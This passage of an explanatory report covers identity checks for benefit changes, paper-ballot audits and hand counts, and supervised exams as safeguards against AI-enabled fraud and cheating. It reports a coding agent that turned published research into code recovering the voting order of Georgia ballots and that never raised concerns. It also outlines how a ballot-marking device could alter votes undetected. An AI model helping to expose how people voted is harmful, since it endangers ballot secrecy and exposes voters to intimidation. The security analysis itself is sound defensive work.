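The agency responds that benefit thefts through direct deposit changes rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, increasingly by phone, and that doing nothing would have failed both beneficiaries and the public. It says such fraud is now at an all-time low. The drop is consistent with the checks working, but the agency introduced several other controls at about the same time, so the drop does not show what the PIN or the visits contributed. The agency acknowledges that it did no cost-benefit analysis of the PIN.

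The two likely frauds among 110,000 claims are also a minimum, since an impostor with complete stolen records might look normal to the software. Undetected fraud slightly strengthens the case for making everyone visit an office, but not the case for screening, which sends only flagged claimants there. Even if 100 of the claims had been fraudulent, a universal rule would have required 1,100 visits for each fraudulent claim.

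The deterrence argument is harder to dismiss. A fraudster who knows he may have to appear in person may never make the call. A check that deterred every fraudster would catch none, so counting caught frauds would make it look useless.

The agency offered some evidence of deterrence in May 2025. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that in four weeks the new tools had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers for which a caller had requested a direct deposit change and failed a security measure. Up to 72 percent of those callers did not try again, which the spokesperson called a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate. The agency estimated the savings at $19.9 million.

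But an honest caller who can't log in may also give up. If the $19.9 million covers those four weeks, that is about $260 million a year, more than twice the losses that Dudek had described. Some of the callers were probably fraudsters whom the old questions would have stopped anyway, and some were probably beneficiaries who couldn't log in. The agency could have estimated how many were beneficiaries by writing to a few hundred of the callers at the address on file and asking whether they had made the request.

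AI could strengthen the agency's case by raising the base rate of fraud. A cloned voice adds little by itself, because the staff who answer do not know what the beneficiary sounds like. Cheap automated calling matters more, since an AI agent with stolen records could try thousands of accounts for a dollar or less per call. If that tripled phone losses, the break-even cost would rise to $60 a visit, and the rule would pay for itself as long as the visits prevented more than about half of the losses. In September 2026 Chad Bungard, chief strategy officer at the inspector general's office, said that criminals were turning to AI to commit fraud (Graham 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). To justify the visits on those grounds, the agency would need to know how many of its fraudulent calls are automated.

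### People who cannot easily come

The cost averages $31 but varies widely. CBPP estimates that 6 million older Americans live more than a 45-mile round trip from their nearest office, measured in a straight line, or at least 22 miles each way. Some critics have overstated the problem by quoting this as 45 miles, or 45 minutes, each way. In North Dakota, 13,000 older people face a round trip of more than 180 miles. Driving 180 miles at 60 miles an hour takes three hours, worth about $70 at the agency's own rate. Over 6 million older people do not drive, and nearly 8 million report a medical condition or disability that makes travel difficult.

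Alaska has three Social Security field offices, and no road connects some of its communities to any of them. According to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026), the agency has sent mobile teams to remote areas and was about to let residents request replacement Social Security cards online. Each year 15,000 people there need a replacement card, and the online option would spare many of them a long trip.

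The burden is worse because it tends to come at a bad time. One commenter pointed out to the agency that people often change banks because something has gone wrong, such as a husband's death, a move to live near a caregiver, or identity theft.

Blind people may still have trouble proving their identity once they reach an office. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, analyzed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed blind and low-vision people about proving their identity to government services. They list 16 participants, although parts of the paper say 13. One woman described check-in kiosks with no braille or raised buttons. A friend had to read the screen to her, and she had to say her Social Security number out loud in the waiting room. Another participant took public transport to repeated appointments with his passport and medical records, afraid of losing them.

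Online checks caused them other problems. Several steps require lining up a document or face in a camera frame, and one participant lost access to her benefit letters because the system kept rejecting photos of her ID. Another steadied his phone at elbow height, then used text-recognition software to check that he had photographed the right side of the card. People who cannot do these steps alone often give a helper their passwords or personal details, which creates a new opportunity for fraud.

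Many participants relied on the phone, the channel that the agency restricted and that voice cloning puts at risk. The study is small and its participants came from mailing lists, so it cannot show how common each problem is, but it identifies checks that some blind people can complete alone. Two participants preferred fingerprints. One participant could use Apple's Face ID, which guides the user with sound and vibration, but needed a sighted person's help with the face check of ID.me, one of the two services people use to log in to Social Security.

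Another had verified her identity on a video call with a company's trained agent, who told her how to hold her documents. Social Security staff can already take identity information over video, but an employee told Nextgov/FCW in 2025 that they rarely do. Video calls from home would expose the agency to face-swapping software. A supervised station in a library or post office, of the kind NIST's guidelines allow, would avoid that risk and spare many people the trip to a field office.

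## Paper ballots, audits and hand counts

Social Security's rule was expensive because the agency could not tell which few callers were impostors and had to check nearly all of them. Checking an election costs much less if voters use paper ballots. Officials need to know only whether the reported winner won, and reading a few dozen randomly chosen ballots is often enough. But the sample is only as reliable as the ballots it comes from, and US states differ in how voters mark their ballots and whether anyone looks at them after the scanner has counted them.

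### Software independence

In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST proposed a test for voting systems called software independence. A system passes if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election outcome. The software may still be faulty or tampered with, but if that makes the wrong candidate win, people can find out from evidence the software could not alter.

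A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the test, because if a fault changes the stored votes, there is nothing to compare them with. A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots passes, because the marks stay on the paper even if the scanner miscounts them. Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger version, in which officials can correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election. Hand-marked ballots normally allow this if officials have kept them safe. A US federal working group later looked for alternatives, but according to NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, each one would probably either require paper records in practice or leave room for undetectable errors.

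After a 2022 primary in DeKalb County, Georgia, a candidate for county commission noticed that she had no votes in the precinct where she had voted for herself. A procedural error had left the scanners unable to count the race correctly. Staff counted about 16,000 paper ballots by hand and corrected the reported outcome, according to *Election Night Hand Counts* (2023), a paper from Verified Voting, a nonprofit that promotes verifiable elections. The hand count would have worked just as well if a hacker had caused the error.

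This makes paper a good safeguard against AI systems that find software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human hackers. The company withheld it from general release and gave roughly fifty organizations early access so they could fix their own software. Whelan (2026) points out in *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* that these organizations included no election authority or election technology vendor.

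An election office that relied only on secure software would have to fix every serious flaw before an attacker found one, and most election offices have little or no dedicated security staff. US offices have also lost federal help. The Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a 2026 survey in which 75 percent of local officials said their state or local government had not made up for the cuts. With paper ballots, officials can correct a miscount without finding the flaw that caused it. According to the same article, voters cast a quarter of all US votes on paperless systems in 2016, but nearly every vote now has a paper record.

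Paper ballots reveal errors only if someone checks them. In November 2020, scanners in Windham, New Hampshire, counted creases in some absentee ballots as votes. The New Hampshire Secretary of State's forensic audit traced the problem largely to a folding machine, leased by the town for other purposes, that had creased the ballots through the spaces where voters make their marks. No routine check caught the error, according to *New Hampshire Election Audit, part 2*, from Princeton's CITP. It was found because a candidate happened to ask for a recount. The advocacy group Free Speech For People (2025) counts 45 states that claim to do some form of post-election audit for at least some contests, so many races could still go unchecked.

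### Hand-marked and machine-printed ballots

Most American voters fill in ovals with a pen. Others use a ballot-marking device, a touch screen that prints their choices on paper, which they then feed into a scanner. Many people with disabilities need these devices, and the printed ballots have no stray or ambiguous marks. In Georgia, everyone who votes in person uses a ballot-marking device.

A ballot-marking device uses software to print the voter's choices on a paper ballot. If it prints the wrong name, only the voter can notice, and only before handing the ballot in. After that, a recount of the paper will repeat the error.

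In a 2020 paper, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how often voters notice when a ballot-marking device prints the wrong choice. They set up realistic polling places in two public libraries and programmed the devices to change one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40 percent of participants looked at the printout, and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Prompting participants to check the printout helped, particularly when they carried a written list of their choices to compare it with.

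Voters in real elections do not seem much more careful. Audrey Haynes and M.V. Hood of the University of Georgia had observers watch voters at Georgia polling places in November 2020. About a fifth looked at their printout for more than five seconds, and nearly a third did not look at all. Other experiments suggest that people who read the printout usually spot a changed vote, so the main weakness is that few voters read it.

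An attacker who wants to reverse a one-point defeat needs to change just over one ballot in 200, because each altered ballot takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If 6.6 percent of the affected voters complain, about one voter in 3,000 reports a problem. A polling place with 1,000 voters would probably get no complaints, and a poll worker who did get one would probably assume that the voter had touched the wrong name and offer a fresh ballot. Even if officials became suspicious, they could not determine how the other voters had meant to vote. The system would fail Rivest and Wack's stronger test, because only a new election could correct the result.

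Another weakness of Georgia's printed ballots is that the scanner reads votes from a QR code, which voters cannot read. Voters can check only the text printed beside it. Free Speech For People considers these ballots inadequate for auditing. Auditors can check whether the code matches the text, but not whether the text matches what the voter touched on the screen.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

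A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn paper ballots and has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong reported outcome. Officials first choose a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand. With a limit of 5 percent, if the reported winner really lost, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count. This does not mean that the reported result has a 95 percent chance of being right.

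Before the audit, officials list where every ballot is stored and publish the machine results, so nobody can adjust the results to fit the sample. Then they draw ballots at random, often by rolling dice in public to start a random number generator. A proposal from Wisconsin Election Integrity, a citizens' group, avoids computers at this stage. People would cut the stack of ballots several times, like a deck of cards, and take the ballot at the bottom of the last cut. The clerk would show it to observers, mark it in red and reseal the bag.

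People read the drawn ballots by eye and calculate whether the sample is strong enough evidence for the reported winner. If it is, they stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count everything by hand. Many audits work differently, and officials may check a fixed number of precincts or machines however close the race is, according to Verified Voting's *Coordinating Audits and Recounts to Strengthen Election Verification* (2022). A sample that is more than enough for a landslide can be far too small for a close race.

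#### Comparing single ballots with their machine records

The most efficient method requires a separate machine record of each ballot, which officials can match to the paper. Suppose the reported winner leads by 10 percentage points. A wrong record can inflate that lead by at most two votes, by turning a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, at least one record in 20 must be wrong.

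The chance that 59 randomly drawn ballots all match their records would then be 0.95 to the 59th power, or slightly under 5 percent, so 59 matching ballots would be enough. The usual method requires about 6.2 divided by the margin, or 62 ballots, so that the audit can recover from a serious error in the sample without going straight to a full count. If the machine recorded a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner on one drawn ballot, the auditors need about 68 more matching ballots. If it recorded a vote for the winner on a ballot that was blank in that race, they need about 14 more.

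The size of the electorate hardly matters. Sixty-two ballots are enough whether 10,000 people voted or 10 million.

#### Polling ballots without such records

Many polling-place scanners keep no records that officials can match to individual paper ballots. Without such records, auditors can only check whether the winner is ahead in a sample of ballots, much as an opinion pollster would.

With a reported split of 55 to 45, auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for every ballot for the reported winner and by 0.9 for every ballot for the loser, and they stop when it reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5 percent risk limit. If the race was really tied, the score doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported split is right, the score tends to grow by about half a percent per ballot and takes roughly 600 ballots on average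 to reach 20, though an unlucky sample can take much longer. The general formula for this average is 2 ln 20 divided by the square of the margin, or 5.99 divided by 0.01 here.

Close races separate the two methods.

| Reported margin | Ballots to compare with machine records | Ballots to poll without records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 600 |
| 1 point | 620 | 60,000 |
| 0.1 points | 6,200 | 6 million |

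At a one-point margin in a race the size of DeKalb's, with 16,000 ballots, a ballot-polling audit would require counting every ballot, while a comparison audit would need only about 620.

Sampling is also cheap. Verified Voting cites an estimate that Minnesota's audit of its 2006 election cost 9 to 10 cents in poll workers' wages for each vote counted by hand, or 1.2 cents per voter. Staff still have to keep the ballots sealed and check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who signed in, because a sample from a stuffed ballot box will match the fraudulent count.

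### Georgia's audit of ballot images

Georgia's secretary of state has added another kind of check, which covers every ballot but uses the images that scanners save during counting instead of the paper. After the primary of May 19, 2026, software from Enhanced Voting, an election technology company, read the images of all 2,081,900 ballots and compared its readings with the official records. On machine-printed ballots, it read the text, not the QR code. County reviewers examined the 23,655 images the software flagged.

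Wilson, Musick and colleagues (2026) write in the company's *Ballot Image Audit Report* that they confirmed the winners of all 1,785 contests and found 159 ballots on which the two readings disagreed.

| Cause | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Different judgments about marks on hand-marked ballots | 74 |
| Counties exported the images and the vote records at different times | 69 |
| A ballot-marking device and a scanner had different candidate lists | 13 |
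| A scanner attached one ballot's record to another ballot | 3 |

Another 102 ballots had images too poor for anyone to read in full, mostly because of faint printing or dirty scanners in three counties.

The 13 ballots with mismatched lists show how odd such errors can be. After officials in Candler County disqualified a candidate, one scanner and the ballot-marking device used different versions of the ballot. On 12 ballots the votes shifted position, so that a "Yes" on a sales tax question counted as a "No". A risk-limiting audit of a statewide race would have missed this, because auditors would have sampled a few ballots and looked at a different contest. The main advantage of an image audit is that it checks every contest on every ballot.

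Image audits became part of the argument over how people should mark their ballots. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reported 23 discrepancies in the June runoff, all on hand-marked ballots, and none among 1,079,408 machine-printed ones. But 16 of May's discrepancies were on machine-printed ballots, and eight of June's 23 came from a printing problem or a file export, not from how voters marked their ballots.

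The comparison also favors printed ballots, because it measures whether two programs read the same ballot the same way, and printed text is easier to read than a pen mark. If a device had printed the wrong name and the voter hadn't noticed, the ballot would still have counted as accurate.

Software that reads ballot images doesn't check the paper ballots, because the images come from the equipment being audited. An attacker who controlled a scanner could alter both the image and the vote record so that they matched. In 2019 Bernhard and three colleagues demonstrated software that automatically alters images of hand-marked ballots. Bernhard now directs security at Enhanced Voting and co-wrote the report.

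The pictures can also be wrong by accident. In May, scanners saved blank pictures for the backs of three ballots, although those sides had votes on them. In June, a rescan in Murray County replaced the picture of one ballot with a duplicate picture of another ballot.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that audits using the paper itself are essential for software independence, and that current voting systems don't attach cryptographic signatures that would let an auditor confirm the image files are genuine and complete. Georgia also ran a risk-limiting audit of the June runoff, which complements the image audit. A person has to compare some of the paper with the machine results, and after that the images are a cheap way to look for small errors everywhere else.

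### Where the error rates for hand counts come from

Some legislators and activists want people to count every ballot by hand on election night, without scanners. Their opponents often quote three figures, 8, 25 and 58 percent, but none of these measures the share of votes that a finished hand count gets wrong. Voting Rights Lab's *Ballot Hand Counts Lead to Inaccuracy* (2024) gives all three. *Impact of Ballot Hand Counting* (2025), a summary on the Wyoming legislature's website, combines two of them into an error rate of 8 to 25 percent for hand counts, against less than 0.5 percent for machines.

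The 8 percent figure goes back to research on New Hampshire, where some towns count by hand and others use scanners. *Using Recounts to Measure the Accuracy of Vote Tabulations* (Ansolabehere and Reeves, 2004) compared each candidate's original total in a town with the recount. In 2002 the hand-counted totals differed from the recount by 0.87 percent on average and the scanned totals by 0.56 percent. Including the town of Bradford, where some initial counts were off by about 20 percent, raises the hand-count average to 2.49 percent. The only 8 percent figure in the results is 8.27 percent, the largest gap for any candidate in a machine-counted town.

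The 8 percent figure may have begun as a slipped decimal point, since the paper's average for hand counts between 1946 and 1962 was 0.83 percent. A November 2022 story in The Columbian, a Washington state newspaper, attributed the 8 percent to Ansolabehere and quoted him as saying that machines are generally twice as accurate as people. That roughly fits 0.87 against 0.56 percent, but 8 percent would be 16 times the 0.5 percent that the story gives for machines.

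The 58 percent comes from a laboratory experiment at Rice University. Goggin and Byrne, in *An Examination of the Auditability of Voter Verified Paper Audit Trail (VVPAT)*, gave 40 students a roll of 120 ballots on receipt paper, of the kind that some touch-screen machines print. Each student worked alone, cut the ballots apart with scissors and counted two races. The students got the margin between the candidates exactly right in 57.5 percent of the 80 counts. A count that was off by one vote was scored as wrong, and the average error in a candidate's total was 1.3 percent.

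Ordinary paper ballots were easier to count. Goggin, Byrne and colleagues, in *Comparing the Auditability of Optical Scan, Voter Verified Paper Audit Trail (VVPAT)*, tested 28 volunteers with an average age of 73, closer to that of real poll workers. Those who counted optical scan ballots got 65 percent of their counts exactly right, with an average error of 0.9 percent. Volunteers' confidence in their counts was not reliably related to their accuracy.

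Groups also make mistakes when they count ballots by hand. In total, 46.7 percent of groups got at least one of four candidates' totals wrong, with an average error of 1.4 percent, according to a page summarizing *Post-Election Auditing Effects of Procedure and Ballot Type on Manual Counting Accuracy* (Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert, 2012). Error rates varied with procedure, and Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) reports a rate of 0.5 to 1 percent when one person read each vote aloud, another checked the ballot and two more kept tallies. The rate reached 2 percent when three people sorted ballots into stacks without dividing up the work.

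The 25 percent figure comes from Nye County, Nevada, where officials who distrusted voting machines organized a hand count of the 2022 midterms. The county clerk, Mark Kampf, gave it after the first day of post-election counting, and it seems to describe the volunteers' first attempts. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nye County hand counts ballots to double-check machine results* reported that teams got through 3,000 ballots by mid-afternoon but had to do many recounts. The teams compared three tallies, so they could catch and fix mistakes before they reached the total.

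Kampf later told county commissioners that the hand count had agreed with the scanners to within 0.11 percent, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nye clerk says hand count was ‘more accurate’ than voting machines*. He attributed most of the difference to marks too small for the scanners to register. Kampf was promoting hand counting, so his figure calls for some caution, but it is the only final one. Volunteers had counted only 17,700 of 20,890 ballots by the certification deadline, according to *Public Comment by Edmond “Buddy” Miller* (Miller, 2023), a submission to Nevada legislators from a lawyer who opposes hand counts. The scanners supplied the official result.

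The better evidence still favors scanners, but by a much smaller margin than the quoted figures. In Wisconsin's 2011 recount, hand-counted totals were off by 0.28 percent and scanned totals by 0.15 percent, according to NTFEC (2023), a task force on election crises. The Concord Monitor (2021) reported that a 2020 recount in one New Hampshire district changed 27 votes in two hand-counted towns and 17 in four machine-counted towns with more than four times as many votes. Miller describes a test in Mohave County, Arizona, where experienced staff made mistakes in 46 of 30,600 race counts, or 0.15 percent. The larger danger is an occasional blunder like Bradford's, which a second count would catch.

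### What a full hand count costs

Georgia carried out the largest hand count in US history after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden led by about 12,000 votes out of 5 million, a margin of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. At that margin, an audit of randomly sampled ballots would have needed a sample of about a million, so the state counted the presidential race on every ballot. The hand count differed from the machine count by about 0.1 percent, and Biden still won. During the count, several counties found a total of a few thousand ballots that staff had left out of the original totals.

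In Cobb County alone, hundreds of people took five days to hand-count one race on about 397,000 ballots. The Columbian reports a county official's estimate that counting every race this way would have taken 100 days. The hand count cost Georgia's counties hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Activists for hand-counting ballots don’t acknowledge drawbacks* from Votebeat, a news site that covers election administration.

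The time a hand count takes depends mainly on the number of races. The Rice groups needed about seven seconds per ballot for each race, not counting breaks or paperwork. At that speed, a team in a precinct with 1,000 ballots would need two hours to count one race and nearly 117 hours to count 60, about the number on Atlanta's ballot in 2020. Real counts are slower. Stern (2022) of the Associated Press reported that about 60 volunteers in Nye County counted some 900 ballots in six hours on the first day. That works out to 24 minutes of volunteer time per ballot.

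California counties that considered giving up their machines estimated what hand counts would require. Shasta County, with 112,000 registered voters, would have needed about 1,200 extra workers and at least $1.65 million in wages to count a general election in time, according to Verified Voting. That is nearly $15 per registered voter, compared with 1.2 cents per voter for Minnesota's sample audit, although the two figures are 17 years apart. Kern County estimated that hand-counting its 2022 midterm ballots would take 103,857 hours of work and cost nearly $1.9 million. Shasta's clerk estimated that hand-counting a presidential primary, which has fewer races, would require 375 extra staff and $658,925, according to States United's *The Reality of Full Hand Counts*.

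### The case for counting by hand

The best argument for hand counts is that anyone can watch one and understand it. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge, and that the country's use of voting computers had violated this principle. Counting paper ballots by hand meets that standard, but scanning them doesn't, and most voters could not follow the statistics of a risk-limiting audit either. After studying nearly 50 recounts, New Hampshire legislator Mark Alliegro sponsored a hand-count bill, partly to give citizens confidence in the result (Fortune, 2022).

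Supporters also point out that a hand count requires no trust in software, which matters more as AI makes software easier to attack. But a risk-limiting audit provides most of the same protection, because a miscount large enough to change the winner will almost always lead to a full hand count. Observers can watch the dice rolls and read the drawn ballots. They have to accept the formula, though a school class could try an example by drawing 59 beads from a box in which one in 20 is a different color.

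Hand counts also include steps that are hard to observe, such as adding up the tally sheets from every table, and many errors occur in that arithmetic. In Gillespie County, Texas, which counted its March 2024 primary by hand, 12 of 13 precincts had mathematical or copying mistakes, according to *Impact of Ballot Hand Counting*. In one precinct, a poll worker wrote 451 instead of 415.

A hand count run by partisans can also go badly wrong. In 2021 Cyber Ninjas, a contractor hired by Arizona's Senate, spent months hand-counting Maricopa County's 2.1 million ballots. Votebeat reports that independent analysts checked about 4,000 of them and found that the contractor's counters had given Donald Trump 12.4 percent more votes than the official results showed. The analysts could find the discrepancy because the county had an independent machine count to compare, which would not exist if ballots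 were counted only by hand.

France is the usual example of a large country that counts by hand in an evening. French voters normally decide one race at a time, and volunteers count at each polling station. Votebeat counters that Georgia's single-race hand count still took days. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Georgia's counties counted hundreds of thousands of ballots centrally, with staff strained by weeks of campaigning and a procedure set up at short notice. An American precinct could probably count its top race by hand in a few hours on election night, but the other 59 races on its ballot are the obstacle to a full hand count.

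Small places can count ballots without machines. Verified Voting lists 613 US jurisdictions that count by hand, many of them single-precinct towns, and thinks they should continue if it works for them. Together they have 0.17 percent of registered voters. Elsewhere, scanning the ballots and then checking a random sample by hand is more accurate than a full hand count, at a small fraction of the cost.

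### What paper leaves exposed

Paper ballots protect the count, but an attacker can also interfere with an election by altering the voter roll. People deleted from a registration database may be unable to vote normally on election day, and a recount can't include ballots they never cast. Most states require officials to log in with a second factor and keep backups, and states also plan for failures at polling places with printed voter lists. A printed list helps if the computers fail on election day, but if it was printed after the intruder changed the database, it will contain those changes. Voters whose names are missing can usually cast provisional ballots, which officials hold until they have checked the person's eligibility.

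Results websites are another weak point. In 2014 hackers broke into the systems of Ukraine's election commission and prepared to publish a false winner on its site. Staff stopped them shortly before results were due. If the false result had appeared, officials could have used the paper ballots to prove the true one, but only after many people had seen the false one. Polling places can limit the damage by posting a signed paper copy of their totals on the door, so parties and reporters can add up the results themselves.

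Paper ballots don't protect against deceptive messages that discourage people from voting, because these messages bypass election systems. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote.

Ballot secrecy is a harder problem because some of the data that make elections checkable can also expose how people voted. *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* demonstrates this with Georgia's May 2026 primary. Max Springer, a Princeton researcher with no background in security, used a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, and paid $20 for access. The agent never refused or raised concerns.

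The flaw had been known since October 2022, when researchers reported that some Dominion scanners, used in 21 states, number their ballot records in an order that looks random but follows a predictable rule. Anyone who knows the rule can put the records back in the order in which people voted. Georgia releases these records on request so that outsiders can check the results. Springer gave the agent the 2022 research, the ballot records and the public lists of early voters, and within hours it recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots, or 98.9 percent of the in-person ballots in 114 counties.

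The order alone does not reveal anyone's vote. But about 1 percent of the early voters in the analysis were each the only person of their party, precinct and ballot type to vote on a particular day, so only one ballot could be theirs. For two places, Springer also obtained scanner logs and voters' check-in times. In Heard County, the agent matched most of the 650 early voters to a specific ballot and the rest to within a single swap. It got the same result for 1,860 voters at a busy site in Cherokee County.

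A commenter on Springer's article objected that these matches are less certain than they look. People who sign in first do not always scan first, and a voter who leaves without scanning would shift every later match by one. Springer could not confirm the matches without asking voters how they had voted. The objection is reasonable for matches that depend on check-in times, but it mostly doesn't apply to voters who could have cast only one of the ballots. An employer or a husband could also intimidate a voter without being certain of a match, just by seeming able to find out how they voted.

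The demonstration also indicates that, in the near term, AI is likely to make known flaws in voting systems easier to exploit. Springer's agent turned a published paper into working code, a job that would previously have taken a trained programmer weeks or months. It did not discover a new flaw. The corrected software was certified in March 2023, so Georgia had had more than three years to install it. Delays like that were safer when few people had the skill to exploit a known flaw.

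Installing the update is the obvious remedy. David Jefferson, a computer scientist commenting on the article, suggested that scanners sort stored records by their contents to remove any trace of the voting order. That would protect secrecy well, but officials could no longer match a record to its paper ballot, which the 62-ballot audit requires. Counties can have both secrecy and the audit if they collect the ballots in a sealed box, mix them, and scan them centrally on a machine that prints a number on each sheet as it goes through.

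## Supervised, handwritten and oral exams

A paper ballot only has to record the voter's choice, however she reached it, but an exam paper is used as evidence that the person named on it could do the work. Even a handwritten answer doesn't provide that evidence if the student wrote it at home with a chatbot open.

Universities and professional bodies are returning to assessments in which an examiner watches the candidate work, partly because markers cannot tell AI-written answers from students' own. In a 2024 paper, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading described submitting GPT-4's answers to real take-home psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers raised concerns about only 6 percent of these answers, and the AI's marks were on average about half a grade boundary higher than real students'. Newer models write much better than GPT-4.

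### The room, the pen and the questions

Supervision, handwriting and oral questioning serve different purposes, and an exam can use one without the others. Press coverage of the return of the blue book, the booklet in which American students handwrite exam answers, tends to treat them as one thing.

Supervised exams prevent cheating mainly because the examiner controls the room. In remote proctoring, staff or software watch a candidate sit an exam at home through a camera and microphone, but the candidate controls the camera, the computer and the room. Fraudsters exploit the same weakness when they feed fake video into an online identity check. A candidate can hide a phone just behind the screen, or a friend can operate the computer from elsewhere. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, 30 students took an exam under Proctorio, a widely used monitoring program,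 and the researchers had asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who reviewed the recordings caught one.

In an exam hall the examiner decides what is on the desk and who else is present, and can walk behind the candidate. That control depends on the staff. In the US college admissions scandal of 2019, a consultant bribed administrators at two test centers so that an accomplice could correct students' answers. An impostor can also get past the identity check with a lookalike's card, as at a bank counter.

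Handwritten exams take away the computer, so students can't use it to browse the web, run hidden programs or paste in text. A university-owned computer that runs only the exam software is nearly as effective. Handwriting adds little protection without supervision, because a student writing 20 words a minute can copy out a chatbot's 500-word answer in 25 minutes.

An examiner's questions test whether the student understands an answer, which a remote proctor who only watches cannot do. A student can memorize an essay she didn't write, but she will struggle to say why she chose one source over another or what would change if an assumption failed. Questions are therefore the main way to check work that students did at home. The questioning still has to happen in person, because software can listen to a video call and show the student suggested replies. In 2025 the startup Cluely sold such a program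 under the slogan "Cheat on Everything".

### The Brown University exams

The best-documented comparison of the same students with and without supervision comes from an economics course at Brown University. The professor, Roberto Serrano, normally held his exams in person. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown and wounded nine. Some students were still too traumatized to enter a classroom, so Serrano set a closed-book midterm that they could take at home, according to *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026).

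Of the 86 students who took the exam on March 5, 2026, 40 scored 100. The average was 96, up from 65 to 80 in earlier years, although Serrano had made the exam harder than usual. One question had a short, direct proof, but when his graders tried it on ChatGPT, they got a convoluted argument by contradiction that also appeared in dozens of scripts. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026) adds that students who often studied together had handed in identical scripts and lost points on the same questions. That looks like collaboration, which was also against the rules but doesn't require AI.

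Serrano then told the class that the final would be in person, and that only the final would count if its results looked very different. Twenty-seven students did not take the final, and 22 of them had scored 100 on the midterm. Gioino reports that all 27 dropped the course, but The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, which draws on Inside Higher Ed, reports that 18 dropped it and nine missed the exam. The 59 who took the final averaged 48.6, the lowest result in the course's history, and 19 of them failed. According to Tom's Hardware, only two came within 10 percent of their midterm score.

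Some of the fall from 96 to 48 would have happened without any cheating. Students had unlimited time for the midterm and three hours for the final, which presumably covered more material. Some may have prepared badly because they expected another take-home exam, and others may have found it hard to take an exam on campus so soon after the shooting.

The format also changed who took the course. Both exams were originally going to be take-home, and enrollment was about triple the usual figure (Svrluga, 2026, *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight*). If 29 of the 59 students were the kind who normally take the course, and they averaged 70 on the final, the other 30 would have had to average only about 28 to bring the class down to 48.6. An influx of weaker students could explain most of the low final average.

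But these explanations make the midterm scores harder to account for without cheating. A larger, weaker and less prepared class should have done worse than earlier classes on a harder exam, but almost half the students got perfect scores. The departures also suggest cheating, since about 81 percent of the students who left had perfect midterm scores, compared with 31 percent of those who stayed.

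This is strong evidence that many people in the class broke the rules, but it doesn't identify them. One student scored 95 on both exams, and some of the 40 with perfect scores may have earned them. Brown's administrators told Serrano to report each case individually, which he called ridiculous. They had a point, since a pattern across 86 scripts cannot prove that any one student cheated. Serrano voided the midterm and made the supervised final worth 80 percent of the course grade, so he did not have to prove who had cheated.

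He has since given up take-home exams and stopped counting homework toward grades. Princeton students had taken exams unsupervised under an honor code since 1893, but in July 2026 the university began requiring a proctor in every exam room.

### How many students cheat with AI

One course with an unusual history is weak evidence of how common such cheating is. The largest survey, led by Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and published in Science in May 2026, covered generative AI use among more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in the United States. About two-thirds used it, and at least 9 percent of those users, or about 6 percent of all students, had used it to cheat. The share was 7 percent among monthly users and 26 percent among daily users.

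The survey dates from spring 2024, so its figures are a minimum for 2026. Chirikov says it already feels as if it came "from a past life". In Britain, surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, found that the share of students using generative AI for assessed work rose from 53 percent in 2024 to 94 percent in 2026, though much of that use is allowed.

The survey also counted only students who had submitted AI-generated content as their own, as Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University point out in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026). A biology student who used AI to answer multiple-choice homework wouldn't have counted, which may be why biology had a rate of only 5 percent. Chirikov's team used an indirect method to make honesty easier, but students still had to recognize that they had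 broken the rules.

Grades provide evidence that doesn't depend on students admitting to cheating. The Decoder describes a UC Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and programming, and the rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework.

Students who rely on AI for homework may also learn less. A second study described by The Decoder followed more than 26,000 Chinese school students for 30 months. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 percent and their exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. Brown economist Sylvia Kuo told the Herald that her students' exam scores had dropped in the past year, although the content had hardly changed in a decade. A poor result on a supervised exam may therefore mean that a student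 cheated earlier, or only that she let AI do the practice.

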